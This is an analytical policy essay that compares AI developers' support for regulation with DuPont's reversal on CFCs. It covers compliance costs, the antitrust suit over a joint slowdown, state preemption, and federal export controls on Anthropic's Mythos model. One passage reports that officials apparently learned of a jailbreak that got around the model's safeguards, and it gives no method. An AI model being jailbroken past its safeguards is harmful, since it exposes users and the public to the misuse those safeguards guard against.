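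Sacks had objected more specifically in October to Anthropic's leaked bill, which treated models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he allowed that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He later estimated that the leading models used roughly 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. By that estimate, a company could exceed the bill's threshold with about a hundredth of the leaders' computing power.

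Anthropic's June framework had already largely addressed this objection. It covered only companies that also had more than $500 million in AI revenue or a very large research budget, so a startup that trained one large model would be exempt until it became a large business. OpenAI's leaders have likewise argued since 2023 that strict rules should not apply to systems far less capable than the best ones. Sacks's point still has some merit in the long run, because fixed thresholds will cover more companies as the industry grows, unless lawmakers raise them.

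Safety advocates also reply that small models can be dangerous, especially when anyone can download and modify them. This is hard to combine with the previous reply, because an exemption for small developers would miss some dangerous models, but without one those developers would have to pay for compliance. Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly favored the exemption, which weakens the charge that they are trying to burden startups.

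Sacks also sees less danger in AI. He told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that concern about AI was "becoming a panic." If he is right, the rules would impose costs for little benefit, and regulatory capture becomes a more plausible explanation for the companies' support. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely could accept his estimate of the costs and still want the rules.

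### What a fixed cost does to a small company

Suppose testing, audits, security and legal work cost every developer, large or small, $20 million a year. The comparison between companies would be the same for any other fixed cost.

| Annual revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $50 million, if there were no exemption | 40% |
| Just over $500 million | 4% |
| $50 billion | 0.04% |

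Sacks is right that the biggest companies can absorb the cost most easily, since a company just above the threshold pays a share of its revenue 100 times larger than the biggest company does. The exemption for companies below the threshold matters even more. Without it, a startup with $50 million in revenue would lose 40% of that revenue and probably could not stay in the market.

An exemption with a sharp cutoff also discourages growth near the line. If a company keeps 20 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, the $20 million cost uses up the profit on $100 million of revenue. A company that crossed the $500 million line would have to reach about $600 million before it made more profit than it had just below the line. Lawmakers could avoid this by phasing in the requirements or charging fees in proportion to revenue.

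A cost of 4% of revenue would matter to a company that trains frontier models, but it probably wouldn't decide whether the company survives. Some developers fall under Anthropic's plan because they spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development, and $20 million is less than 2% of that budget. The price of computing power keeps out far more competitors than these rules would.

The proposed rules would apply first to the companies that proposed them, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would be above any likely threshold. Defenders of the proposals often point this out, but it is weak evidence of sincerity when compliance costs those companies 0.04% of revenue, because a large company might gladly pay that much to make a smaller competitor pay 4%.

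### The lawsuit over a joint slowdown

Some customers have made a different accusation, that the leading developers agreed to compete less. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. Their case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies on section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. They seek triple damages for a nationwide class of subscribers and a court order ending the alleged agreement.

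The plaintiffs argue that the companies made their deal in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and approving posts by Musk, Altman and Hassabis as the acceptance. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) points out that the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses and does not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. It also cites a statement signed in July by senior staff from several developers, which described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. In September, Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

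Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. The plaintiffs use this exchange to argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway. The exchange is at least as consistent with the two executives disagreeing about what the law already allowed.

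Customers usually bring antitrust suits because a price went up. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) describes plaintiffs who say they pay the same price for a product that is improving too slowly. They call the difference a "quality-adjusted overcharge." The idea is close to a quota rent, the extra amount producers could charge for the same chemical under a cap on CFCs. An agreement to slow down would let AI companies charge the same price for less progress and perhaps save on research.

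The plaintiffs concede that the alleged agreement is too recent to have affected any product on sale. They also have to show that there was an agreement, and when the executives endorsed pacing, none of them named a rate of progress or a date. A court might read the posts as a shared opinion about policy. The reports of regular meetings between the companies could matter more, depending on what they discussed.

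The case is at an early stage. By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, whose responses were due on 14 and 15 October. Nobody had settled, and the court had not certified a class, so the plaintiffs did not yet formally represent other subscribers. The first case conference is due on 23 December.

Even if the plaintiffs win, the ruling may have little bearing on the laws that the companies have requested. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. American law also generally protects joint lobbying. DuPont also wanted governments to limit CFCs, and a company can profit from such a limit without breaking antitrust law.

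### The request for an antitrust waiver

People who agree on little else about AI were suspicious of Amodei's request for a waiver. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who has called for tougher treatment of technology companies, said there was "no world" in which he would grant one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, doubted that companies were sincere in asking for more safety rules while also seeking permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse but supported safety talks under a different structure.

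How useful the waiver would be to a cartel depends on its scope. Amodei publicly asked for a narrow one, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies approaching Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A cartel would have little use for permission to compare methods for testing dangerous models, but permission to agree on when to release new models would be very useful to it, even if the companies wanted that permission for safety reasons.

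Companies may also need less antitrust protection than they have asked for. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. A joint slowdown is harder to fit within that law than shared research is. In November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were asked whether the law should treat such a slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection.

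The Trump administration has accused the companies of "moat-digging," meaning that they want rules to keep competitors out. But Trump also asked why they would want regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy." These criticisms are hard to reconcile, because the same rule could hardly protect the largest developers from competition and also ruin them, unless the companies expect a milder version than the one they have asked for.

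### How to tell capture from sincere concern

A company that wants to burden its rivals and one that fears a catastrophe may ask for the same audit. The best way to tell them apart is to look for rules that would cost the proposer more than they would cost its competitors. Amodei's proposed wait before a company uses a new model for AI research could be such a rule. If slower research reduced a developer's $50 billion revenue by 1%, the developer would lose $500 million, or 25 times the compliance bill in the example above.

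The effect on competition would depend on which models the rule covered. If it applied only to models that advanced the frontier, the leading developer would have to wait while others caught up. If every large developer had to wait after each improvement to its own models, the rule would slow the challengers too and could preserve the leader's advantage. Anthropic's support for the narrower version would be good evidence against capture if the company expected to stay in the lead.

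Another clue to a company's motives is who it thinks should pay for testing. A company that wanted to burden its rivals would prefer equal fees for everyone. One that only wanted models tested should be willing to let the government fund the tests for smaller developers, or to pay fees in proportion to its revenue. OpenAI's plan for federally funded testing partly meets this standard, but its plan for annual audits at each developer's expense does not. Google's proposal for an industry-funded body might meet it, depending on how the companies divided the bill.

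Companies can also slow down without a law, as Sacks argued in remarks reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). Amodei has since confirmed that Anthropic pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. That was a sacrifice, because competitors did not have to do the same. But the delay was short, and according to VandeHei and Allen, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believed at the time that their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release. Anthropic may therefore have had reasons to wait that were unrelated to influencing policy.

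The developers' record on legislation does not fit a simple theory of capture, in which large companies support expensive rules to hurt small ones. On that theory, OpenAI and Google should have welcomed the Massachusetts proposal, which included frequent outside evaluations and exempted smaller developers. They opposed it, though they could easily have afforded it. Anthropic's leaked bill is more consistent with self-interest, because it would have overridden some state laws and made it hard for the government to block a model. Both provisions would have reduced Anthropic's own obligations, but neither would have raised a smaller competitor's costs.

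## The view that firms turn to avoid stricter or uneven rules

A company that expects the government to regulate its product has to compare the rule it would get by resisting with the rule it could get by negotiating. On this view, DuPont supported an international limit on CFCs in 1986 because it expected the United States to regulate CFCs anyway. A treaty would probably be milder than an American law and would also apply to DuPont's European competitors.

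This argument requires only that the company lose less under the common rule than it would otherwise. The company does not need to have a safer product to sell or to expect higher prices.

### How the calculation works

Suppose a strict domestic law would cost a company $100 million a year, with $60 million spent on compliance and $40 million in sales lost to foreign rivals not covered by the law. A milder international rule would cost it $30 million a year to comply with, and it would lose no sales because its rivals would face the same rule. If supporting the milder rule would reliably prevent the strict law, the company should do so once it thinks the strict law has more than a 30% chance of passing otherwise (0.3 × $100 million = $30 million).

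If foreign rivals also had to obey the strict law, it would cost the company only $60 million, and the company could hold out until the chance of that law passing reached 50%. So uneven rules make a company more willing to accept a common rule, but they don't give it a reason to want a strong one. The company would prefer a common rule that cost only $5 million if that rule would also prevent the strict law.

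### What the aerosol ban cost American producers

DuPont had already experienced the effects of a purely American rule. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that DuPont and other US manufacturers lost 20% of the world market because of the ban on CFC aerosols, while ICI and Atochem went on selling CFCs for the same use in Europe. In 1980, the European Community required a 30% cut in CFC aerosol use from the 1976 level. Gill's *Lessons from Montréal* reports that use had already fallen by 28%, so the rule required almost no further reduction.

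The 20% figure probably overstates the effect of the ban. Gill, citing the American negotiator Richard Benedick, writes that US demand for aerosol products had fallen 66% from its peak by 1977, a year before the federal ban. American producers would have lost much of that market anyway because consumers were worried.

DuPont's managers nonetheless blamed the regulators as well as the public. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, they believed the government had acted on fears that activists had exaggerated, not on scientific facts. The change also came too fast for DuPont to bring a less harmful propellant to market. A spokesman complained that the schedule left the company "without a short-term replacement for aerosol products."

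### The threat of American rules from 1980 to 1986

In 1980, after the National Academy of Sciences predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy 16% of the ozone layer, the EPA proposed extending its controls to other uses and, in time, banning the chemicals. DuPont organized against this serious threat of strict domestic regulation.

The calculation above suggests why DuPont fought, despite the apparent conflict with this explanation. It had a good chance of winning, and it did win. There was also no treaty under negotiation that could have restrained ICI or Atochem, so DuPont had no common rule to ask for. It could only accept or oppose another American rule.

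By 1986 both conditions had changed. The Vienna Convention had given governments a forum to negotiate a limit on all the large producers. In the United States, environmental groups were demanding immediate cuts, and the EPA's new administrator, Lee Thomas, said society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere. Gill adds that activists had sued the EPA to force it to adopt stronger rules. Such a lawsuit matters because a court can compel an agency to act even when the administration does not want it to.

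The best direct evidence for this view is that DuPont's Joe Steed and the industry alliance's Kevin Fay believed strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry moved first. DuPont officials helped with the history that reports this, which might be a reason for caution. But the company's official explanation was that it had simply followed the science. Admitting that its staff feared regulation is unflattering to DuPont, so the admission is more credible than most of what the company said about itself.

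DuPont's conduct in 1987 also fits this view. The company chose the Montreal compromise over a stricter American law, but first wanted assurance that European producers would gain no advantage.

According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont's managers also recognized in March 1988 that the Ozone Trends Panel's findings would soon lead the government to bring forward its timetable. Malloy, DuPont's vice president for external affairs, warned colleagues that other producers would announce their withdrawal from CFCs if DuPont did not. By then DuPont had little hope of a milder rule, but it could still get credit for withdrawing first.

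Gill also claims that American companies became more open to regulation because uniform federal rules would be cheaper than differing state laws. This is plausible for the 1970s, when Oregon banned CFC aerosols and other states considered doing so. It is less convincing for 1986, because a federal ban had largely settled the question of aerosols eight years earlier. In 1986 DuPont was worried about differences between countries, whereas the main dispute for AI developers has been about differences between American states.

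### The fear of fifty standards

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* argues for a single national rule. It warns that, with several hundred state bills under consideration, AI companies could face 50 different safety standards, each with its own reporting requirements and agency. It also objects that California, where most of the leading developers are based, could effectively set policy for the whole country.

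These objections are hard to reconcile. If every company ends up following California's rules, they all face one standard, though not one that Congress chose, so the remaining complaint is about how strict the standard is or who wrote it. Companies that argue against a patchwork often want both uniform rules and lighter ones, and only a specific proposal makes clear which matters more to them.

In March 2025, OpenAI proposed that companies that voluntarily let a federal AI safety institute review their models should receive protection from liability, including from state rules on the security of frontier models. In an interview published by Insurance Journal (2025), Lehane said that avoiding state requirements should be part of a company's incentive to take part. OpenAI was asking to replace mandatory state laws with a voluntary federal review.

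### The moratorium of 2025

Congress then considered removing the state laws without replacing them. On 22 May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The Senate struck out the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

Anthropic opposed the moratorium. Amodei wrote that his company had long preferred a uniform federal approach to a patchwork of state laws, but that the moratorium "would have blocked any action without offering a federal alternative." He had proposed a national standard months earlier. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 that September, it repeated its preference for federal rules and added that AI would keep advancing while Washington tried to agree on them (Anthropic, 2025).

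Supporters of the moratorium argued that state rules would cause the United States to lose the AI race to China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) finds the same theme in the industry's submissions to the government that March. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030," and Google described a global competition whose outcome policy decisions would determine.

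Abiri, a law professor, thinks this argument fails even if national security is all that matters. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If rivals catch up that quickly, a country that gives up safety rules for speed gains only a brief lead. A defender of the moratorium could reply that a small gap makes every delay more dangerous, but this reply holds only if the rules would cause much delay. Abiri disputes that too, arguing that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty.

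DuPont behaved similarly in 1980. A company that sees no way to bind its foreign competitors points to their freedom to argue against any rule at home. In 1986, once governments were negotiating a treaty, DuPont cited the same competitors as a reason to have one.

### Later attempts to override state laws

After the Senate vote, the administration tried to get the same result through an executive order. The order, issued on 11 December 2025, sought to discourage state AI laws and directed White House advisers to work with Congress on a uniform federal framework that would preempt them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the White House had delayed the order after an early draft leaked and members of Congress, including some Republicans, objected. The final version limited the proposed preemption in ways the draft had not.

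By 2026, the main proposals in Congress offered some regulation in return for limits on state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labor unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

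Senators were negotiating a stronger bargain by September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would give developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had not published the bill's text.

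| Proposal | What would replace state rules | Developers' positions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's request, March 2025 | Voluntary federal review | OpenAI's own proposal |
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Nothing | Anthropic opposed it |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | Audits twice a year, during a three-year freeze | OpenAI welcomed it as a step forward; Anthropic asked for more |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | A duty of care and a federal power to block models | None stated publicly on a text, since there was none |
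| Anthropic's leaked bill, October 2026 | Outside evaluation and a narrow power to block | Anthropic's own draft, for some state laws only |

The other large developers have said less. Pielemeier and colleagues found that Google appeared to defer to federal authority on national security but had not taken an explicit position on preemption. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has criticized the current patchwork as "regulation without transparent or complete rules." Meta's main statement on cooperation covers only work between the leading developers and the US government, not agreements between countries.

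### Reverse federalism and Anthropic's condition

Bordelon (2026), in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, reports that the industry's push for a friendly federal law was failing by May 2026, and that OpenAI's Lehane had turned to a backup plan he calls reverse federalism. OpenAI would persuade large states to pass similar laws until these amounted to a national standard, which Congress could adopt later.

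In his July essay, Lehane listed the elements he wanted state rules to have in common: published safety frameworks with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned against "policy creep" beyond them. He argued that states should not handle major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews, because federal experts have the necessary resources and access to classified systems. This division of labor is reasonable if the federal experts do the reviews, but no law required them to when Lehane wrote.

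Gizmodo described OpenAI's strategy more critically, as an effort to make the patchwork as favorable to the company as possible. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) credits OpenAI with influencing the transparency laws in California and New York, and reports that the company has since hired more staff for state policy.

Matching state laws can raise standards or hold them down, depending on where a state starts. A state with no rules would gain a lot by copying Illinois's law, which requires annual audits. But in August OpenAI cited Illinois as the model when it lobbied against stricter evaluations proposed in Massachusetts. The next month Lehane wrote that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place," and urged states to "raise the bar" until Congress acted.

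In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Congress should not preempt state law unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as the company's own framework. Even then, Anthropic wrote, preemption should be "surgical" and leave states free to regulate matters the federal law does not cover, such as child safety and consumer protection. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported the announcement as a response to President Trump, who had urged Congress to override state rules.

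Anthropic's framework called for a power to block dangerous models that went beyond "existing proposals in Congress," so the Obernolte and Trahan draft, published six days earlier, presumably did not meet this condition. Lehane, by contrast, called that draft "a productive step forward" with many provisions worth supporting. He argued that no draft with a realistic chance of passing would be perfect.

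OpenAI's approach makes it easier to pass a federal law, but that law could be weak and still displace stronger state rules. Anthropic's approach protects the state rules, but if Congress never meets the condition, the country keeps a patchwork that both companies say they dislike. Anthropic also seems to have relaxed its own test that a federal law be at least as strong as the June framework. The bill it circulated that autumn would have overridden some state laws while allowing the government to block a model only if a catastrophe was imminent.

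### Federal intervention in model releases

The administration had promised not to regulate AI, but it became a source of unpredictable rules. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June an executive order set up a voluntary program for developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

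Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export license. Anthropic would need a license before it gave any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Mythos or to Fable, its new public model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the use of export controls on AI models and access to them unprecedented.

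The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic switched off both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. It said the examples it had reviewed exposed only minor flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases.

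Anthropic was not a neutral judge of its own model. But if its comparison was right, the order was uneven in much the same way as the aerosol ban, because one company had to withdraw a product while its competitors kept selling similar ones.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on procedures for future models. Officials kept the option of restoring the controls.

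By then OpenAI had been affected too. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it told the government who they were. It released the model more widely in July. Altman at first said the process was not "optimal," but called it "very productive" once OpenAI could go ahead. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that the White House denied having approved or disapproved the release.

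The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone. Without a statute, the administration decides what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it. The think tank is a frequent critic of Trump, but the center-right Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June. The administration finished its framework in August and kept it secret. In October, Conner (2026), who also wrote the licensing paper, noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

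The companies reacted as this explanation would predict. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some people in the industry, which had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach, now wished for the kind of regulation Biden had favored. Biden's executive order had required developers to share safety test results, a requirement Trump scrapped. A source told Axios that an agreed way to rate the severity of jailbreaks might have made the export controls unnecessary. In July, Lehane argued that "an undefined federal process" was as unlikely as a patchwork of state laws to produce a coherent system.

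However, the order does not explain everything the companies asked for. Anthropic had already published its proposal for a federal power to block models on 10 June, two days before the letter arrived, though the dispute may have strengthened its wish for a legal process that was, in its words, "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

### A possible ban and the 2026 election

The pressure became more political in September, less than two months before the midterm elections. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause that would make the most advanced AI illegal. Other members of Congress were begging the House speaker, Mike Johnson, to keep the chamber in session so they could respond to the threat from AI.

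Berkowitz, a journalist, suggested that publicly putting safety ahead of growth might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown "that's not on its terms." He had no internal documents to support this interpretation, but the timing gives it some support. Reuters had reported the Senate talks the day before Amodei published his first essay on pacing, and the heads of the other leading developers endorsed the essay within nine hours.

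A ban on the most advanced models would cost their developers far more than any mix of state laws, so even a small chance of a ban could give them reason to accept a lot of regulation. DuPont was in a similar position in 1986, when EPA officials were calling for an immediate 85% cut in CFCs and a freeze at current output looked moderate by comparison.

David Sacks suspected that the new enthusiasm for pacing was "an election-season psyop." If he had been right, the companies should have lost interest after the vote on 3 November. Four weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI asked for more than they had in September. That counts against Sacks's explanation, but not against the broader one that firms turn to avoid stricter or uneven rules, since a new Congress might still act after the election.

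### When the threat leads to strong rules and when it leads to weak ones

A company that wants to escape uneven rules can ask for either a strong common rule or a law that cancels the existing rules and adds little. Its choice should depend on what lawmakers will pass.

Suppose that separate state laws would cost a developer $50 million a year. A federal law replacing them would cost $20 million a year if it had serious testing requirements and $5 million if it had almost none. If the stronger law has a 60% chance of passing, the expected cost of asking for it is $32 million (0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 50). Asking for the weaker law has the same expected cost if that law has a 40% chance of passing (0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 50), so the developer should ask for the weaker law only if its chance is higher than that.

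The Senate's 99 to 1 vote showed that Congress was very unlikely to override state laws without adding federal requirements. Since then, the main proposals in Congress have combined preemption with audits, testing or a power to block models. On this reasoning, OpenAI moved from supporting voluntary review in 2025 to supporting mandatory national rules in 2026 partly because lawmakers had refused to grant preemption alone. If a future Congress became willing to grant it alone, a company with no other motive for supporting mandatory rules would go back to asking for that.

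The kind of threat also matters. A weak federal law could free developers from state rules, but it would not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls again. A company that wants protection from that needs a statute that defines when the government may block a model and lets a court review the decision. So arbitrary federal action should lead developers to support a real power to block models on narrow grounds. Anthropic's leaked bill, which includes an imminence test and a role for the courts, closely fits that description.

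Foreign competition strengthens the case for a common rule only when governments have some chance of binding the foreign competitors to it. Governments had that chance with DuPont's competitors in 1986, but they do not yet have it with Chinese AI developers. American developers can therefore cite Chinese competition as a reason for lighter rules at home, as OpenAI and Google did in 2025.

Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium is the hardest fact for this explanation to account for. The moratorium would have spared the company ten years of differing state laws without requiring anything in return. A firm that cared only about avoiding strict or uneven rules would have supported it or at least kept quiet. Anthropic may have thought state disclosure laws would be little burden, since it already published much of what they required. But that would explain only indifference, not why Anthropic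 argued publicly against a measure that would have reduced its own obligations.

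## The view that firms turn when evidence of harm is firm

DuPont said it reversed its position because it followed the science. In 1975 it promised to stop making CFCs if research showed that they were dangerous. It helped pay for the research, and in 1988 it gave up CFCs within days of a report that ozone was thinning over populated countries. If evidence changed DuPont's position, AI developers should accept limits soon after the harm is beyond serious dispute, even when the limits cost them money.

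### The 1975 pledge

DuPont said in a *New York Times* advertisement on 30 June 1975 that it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed that some fluorocarbons endangered health by depleting ozone. Maxwell and Briscoe quote another version of the promise from that year, in which the condition was "credible research" showing a significant threat to health or the environment. DuPont did not specify in either version how much ozone loss would count, who would judge the research or how soon production would stop.

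Greenpeace's *Du Pont* treats the pledge as public relations, and quotes DuPont's chairman telling a trade magazine two weeks later that the ozone theory was "utter nonsense." But in 1972, before anyone had blamed its product and two years before Molina and Rowland's paper, DuPont invited other manufacturers to discuss what happened to fluorocarbons after their release. Andersen and colleagues write that 19 companies then formed a research program, which eventually spent at least $20 million at universities and government laboratories. The program also gave DuPont its main argument for delay, that regulators should wait for the results.

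In a teaching case, the business school INSEAD (2026) asks why DuPont did not act in the early 1970s. DuPont would answer that nobody had measured any ozone loss, a point it was still making in 1979. But CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. By the time instruments detect a loss, the chemicals that will cause further losses are already in the air, so a company that waits for a measurement will act late.

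### The forecasts of the early 1980s

In reports of 1982 and 1983, the National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of eventual ozone loss from the 16% it had predicted a few years earlier to between 2% and 4%. DuPont's decision to stop its research on substitutes could have been a reasonable response to that change, but the date of the decision is uncertain. Greenpeace says DuPont suspended the work once Reagan took office, in January 1981, before either report came out. Maxwell and Briscoe attribute the decision to both the science and the politics. If Greenpeace is right about the date, DuPont cared more about the fading threat of regulation than about the forecasts.

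The lower forecasts were also a poor reason to stop the research completely. An estimate that had fallen by at least three-quarters in a few years could rise again, and DuPont later said that it needed about five years to bring substitutes to market. A company that expected to honor its pledge should have kept some of the research going in case the forecasts worsened.

### 1986: a decision without proof

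In a statement in September 1986, DuPont gave two reasons for having opposed further rules: it had expected researchers to answer the main questions fairly soon, and world production of CFCs had not been growing. By 1986 production had returned to its mid-1970s level and was rising, and DuPont expected the uncertainty to last for many more years. It supported a limit because proof would take too long, whereas under its 1975 pledge it would act only once there was proof.

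The danger DuPont described was also distant. The models predicted significant ozone loss if emissions grew to three to five times their level at the time. Emissions would triple in about 37 years at 3% growth a year, and in about 23 years at 5%. These rates are illustrative, since Maxwell and Briscoe say only that the company expected growth of several percentage points a year. Steed and McFarland's assessment therefore seems to have persuaded managers to act on a forecast, which is to DuPont's credit.

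The statement did not mention the ozone hole, and it cited measurements that showed no lasting change in global ozone over 20 years. But that December, according to Montague's *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone*, a company spokesman said DuPont had acted on recent findings that CFCs destroy ozone and on the discovery of a 40% drop over the South Pole. Scientists had not yet agreed on what caused that drop, and Andersen and colleagues write that the British team that reported it had gone beyond its evidence in blaming CFCs.

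Evidence explains DuPont's choice of limit less well. Because CFCs last so long, chlorine keeps building up in the atmosphere even when emissions stay level. *Studies on Ozone Destruction Expand Beyond Antarctic* (Zurer, 1988) quotes Peter Usher, a United Nations official, who put the chlorine concentration at about 3 parts per billion and expected it to reach 6 or 7 even under the Montreal Protocol's cuts. In 1986 DuPont's managers had favored holding production at its existing level, which would have let chlorine rise even further. The company's modeling gave it a reason to worry about growth, and a freeze was about the mildest policy that would address that.

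### What the Ozone Trends Panel found

NASA and four other organizations set up the Ozone Trends Panel in October 1986, partly to check satellite data that seemed to show global ozone falling by about 1% a year. More than 100 scientists reanalyzed nearly all the ground and satellite measurements and concluded that the satellite figure was much too high because part of the instrument had degraded in orbit.

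The remaining loss was smaller but harder to dismiss. After allowing for natural variation such as the solar cycle, the panel found that ozone had fallen by 1.7% to 3.0% between 1969 and 1986 from about the latitude of New Orleans to that of Reykjavik. In winter the loss was 2.3% to 6.2%, whereas most models had predicted 0.8% to 2.0%. When DuPont dropped its substitutes, the Academy was forecasting an eventual loss of 2% to 4%. By 1986, much of the northern hemisphere had already lost nearly that much.

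The panel was more careful about the cause than press reports suggested, writing that the northern losses "may be due wholly, or in part," to trace gases, mainly CFCs. It was more confident about Antarctica, where research flights in August and September 1987 had found chlorine monoxide at about 500 times its normal level. Chlorine monoxide forms when chlorine attacks ozone, and the instruments recorded ozone falling where chlorine monoxide was most abundant.

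By March 1988, "proof" therefore meant a measured ozone loss over populated areas and a confirmed mechanism over Antarctica. Nobody had shown that the loss had damaged anyone's health. DuPont's pledge had referred to a health hazard, so a company looking for an excuse could have argued that the evidence still fell short. DuPont decided to stop making CFCs anyway, based on an executive summary that NASA released on 15 March. That decision is the strongest point in favor of DuPont's own account.

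### Who decided that proof had arrived

The strongest point against this view is DuPont chairman Richard Heckert's letter of 4 March 1988. He told the senators that the evidence did not point to a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions," and that nobody could measure how much CFCs had contributed to any observed ozone change. The second claim was already doubtful for Antarctica. NJIT's chronology records that the 1987 expedition had identified chlorine chemicals as the main cause of the ozone hole by October, and that a scientific conference confirmed this in November. That firm evidence had not changed DuPont's position in the four months before Heckert wrote, but evidence about the northern hemisphere changed it in nine days.

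DuPont judged for itself when the condition in its pledge had been met, and it relied heavily on one of its own scientists, McFarland. He later told Congress that he had studied atmospheric ozone at a US government agency before joining DuPont in 1983 (McFarland (2007), in *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D*). He served on the panel with Rowland, whose theory DuPont had disputed for years. McFarland had helped to examine the data before he recommended cutting production, which may explain why managers decided so fast. He probably also knew what the panel was likely to conclude when Heckert wrote his letter, but it is unclear whether he had told Heckert.

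Other producers had the same report and reached a different conclusion. In May 1988 Robert Orfeo of Allied-Signal, DuPont's largest American competitor, told Zurer that "industry silence doesn't mean we agree with the ozone trends panel." He also chaired the industry's research program, which had obtained the panel's raw data for its own analysis. A Canadian government scientist accused the panel of manipulating the ground measurements, though most researchers at the meeting where he spoke accepted the panel's methods. In Britain, ICI was slow to accept the science even after the Montreal Protocol. Since these companies all had the same evidence, something else, such as DuPont's lead in substitutes or McFarland's seat on the panel, must explain why DuPont moved first.

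DuPont insisted that money played no part in its decision. Dwight Bedsole, a company official, told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effect during the week of the decision. Maxwell and Briscoe are skeptical, with good reason. DuPont's managers had worked out in 1986 what leaving CFCs would mean commercially, so they had little need to discuss it again. They also knew that the panel's findings would bring stricter rules sooner.

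DuPont's later conduct supports the evidence view somewhat better. In January 1990 the company testified that moving the phase-out up to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption," according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation. Less than two years later it adopted 1996 as its own deadline. New findings on ozone loss apparently led the company to change its position again, though it may also have learned that the change would cost less than it had claimed.

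### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

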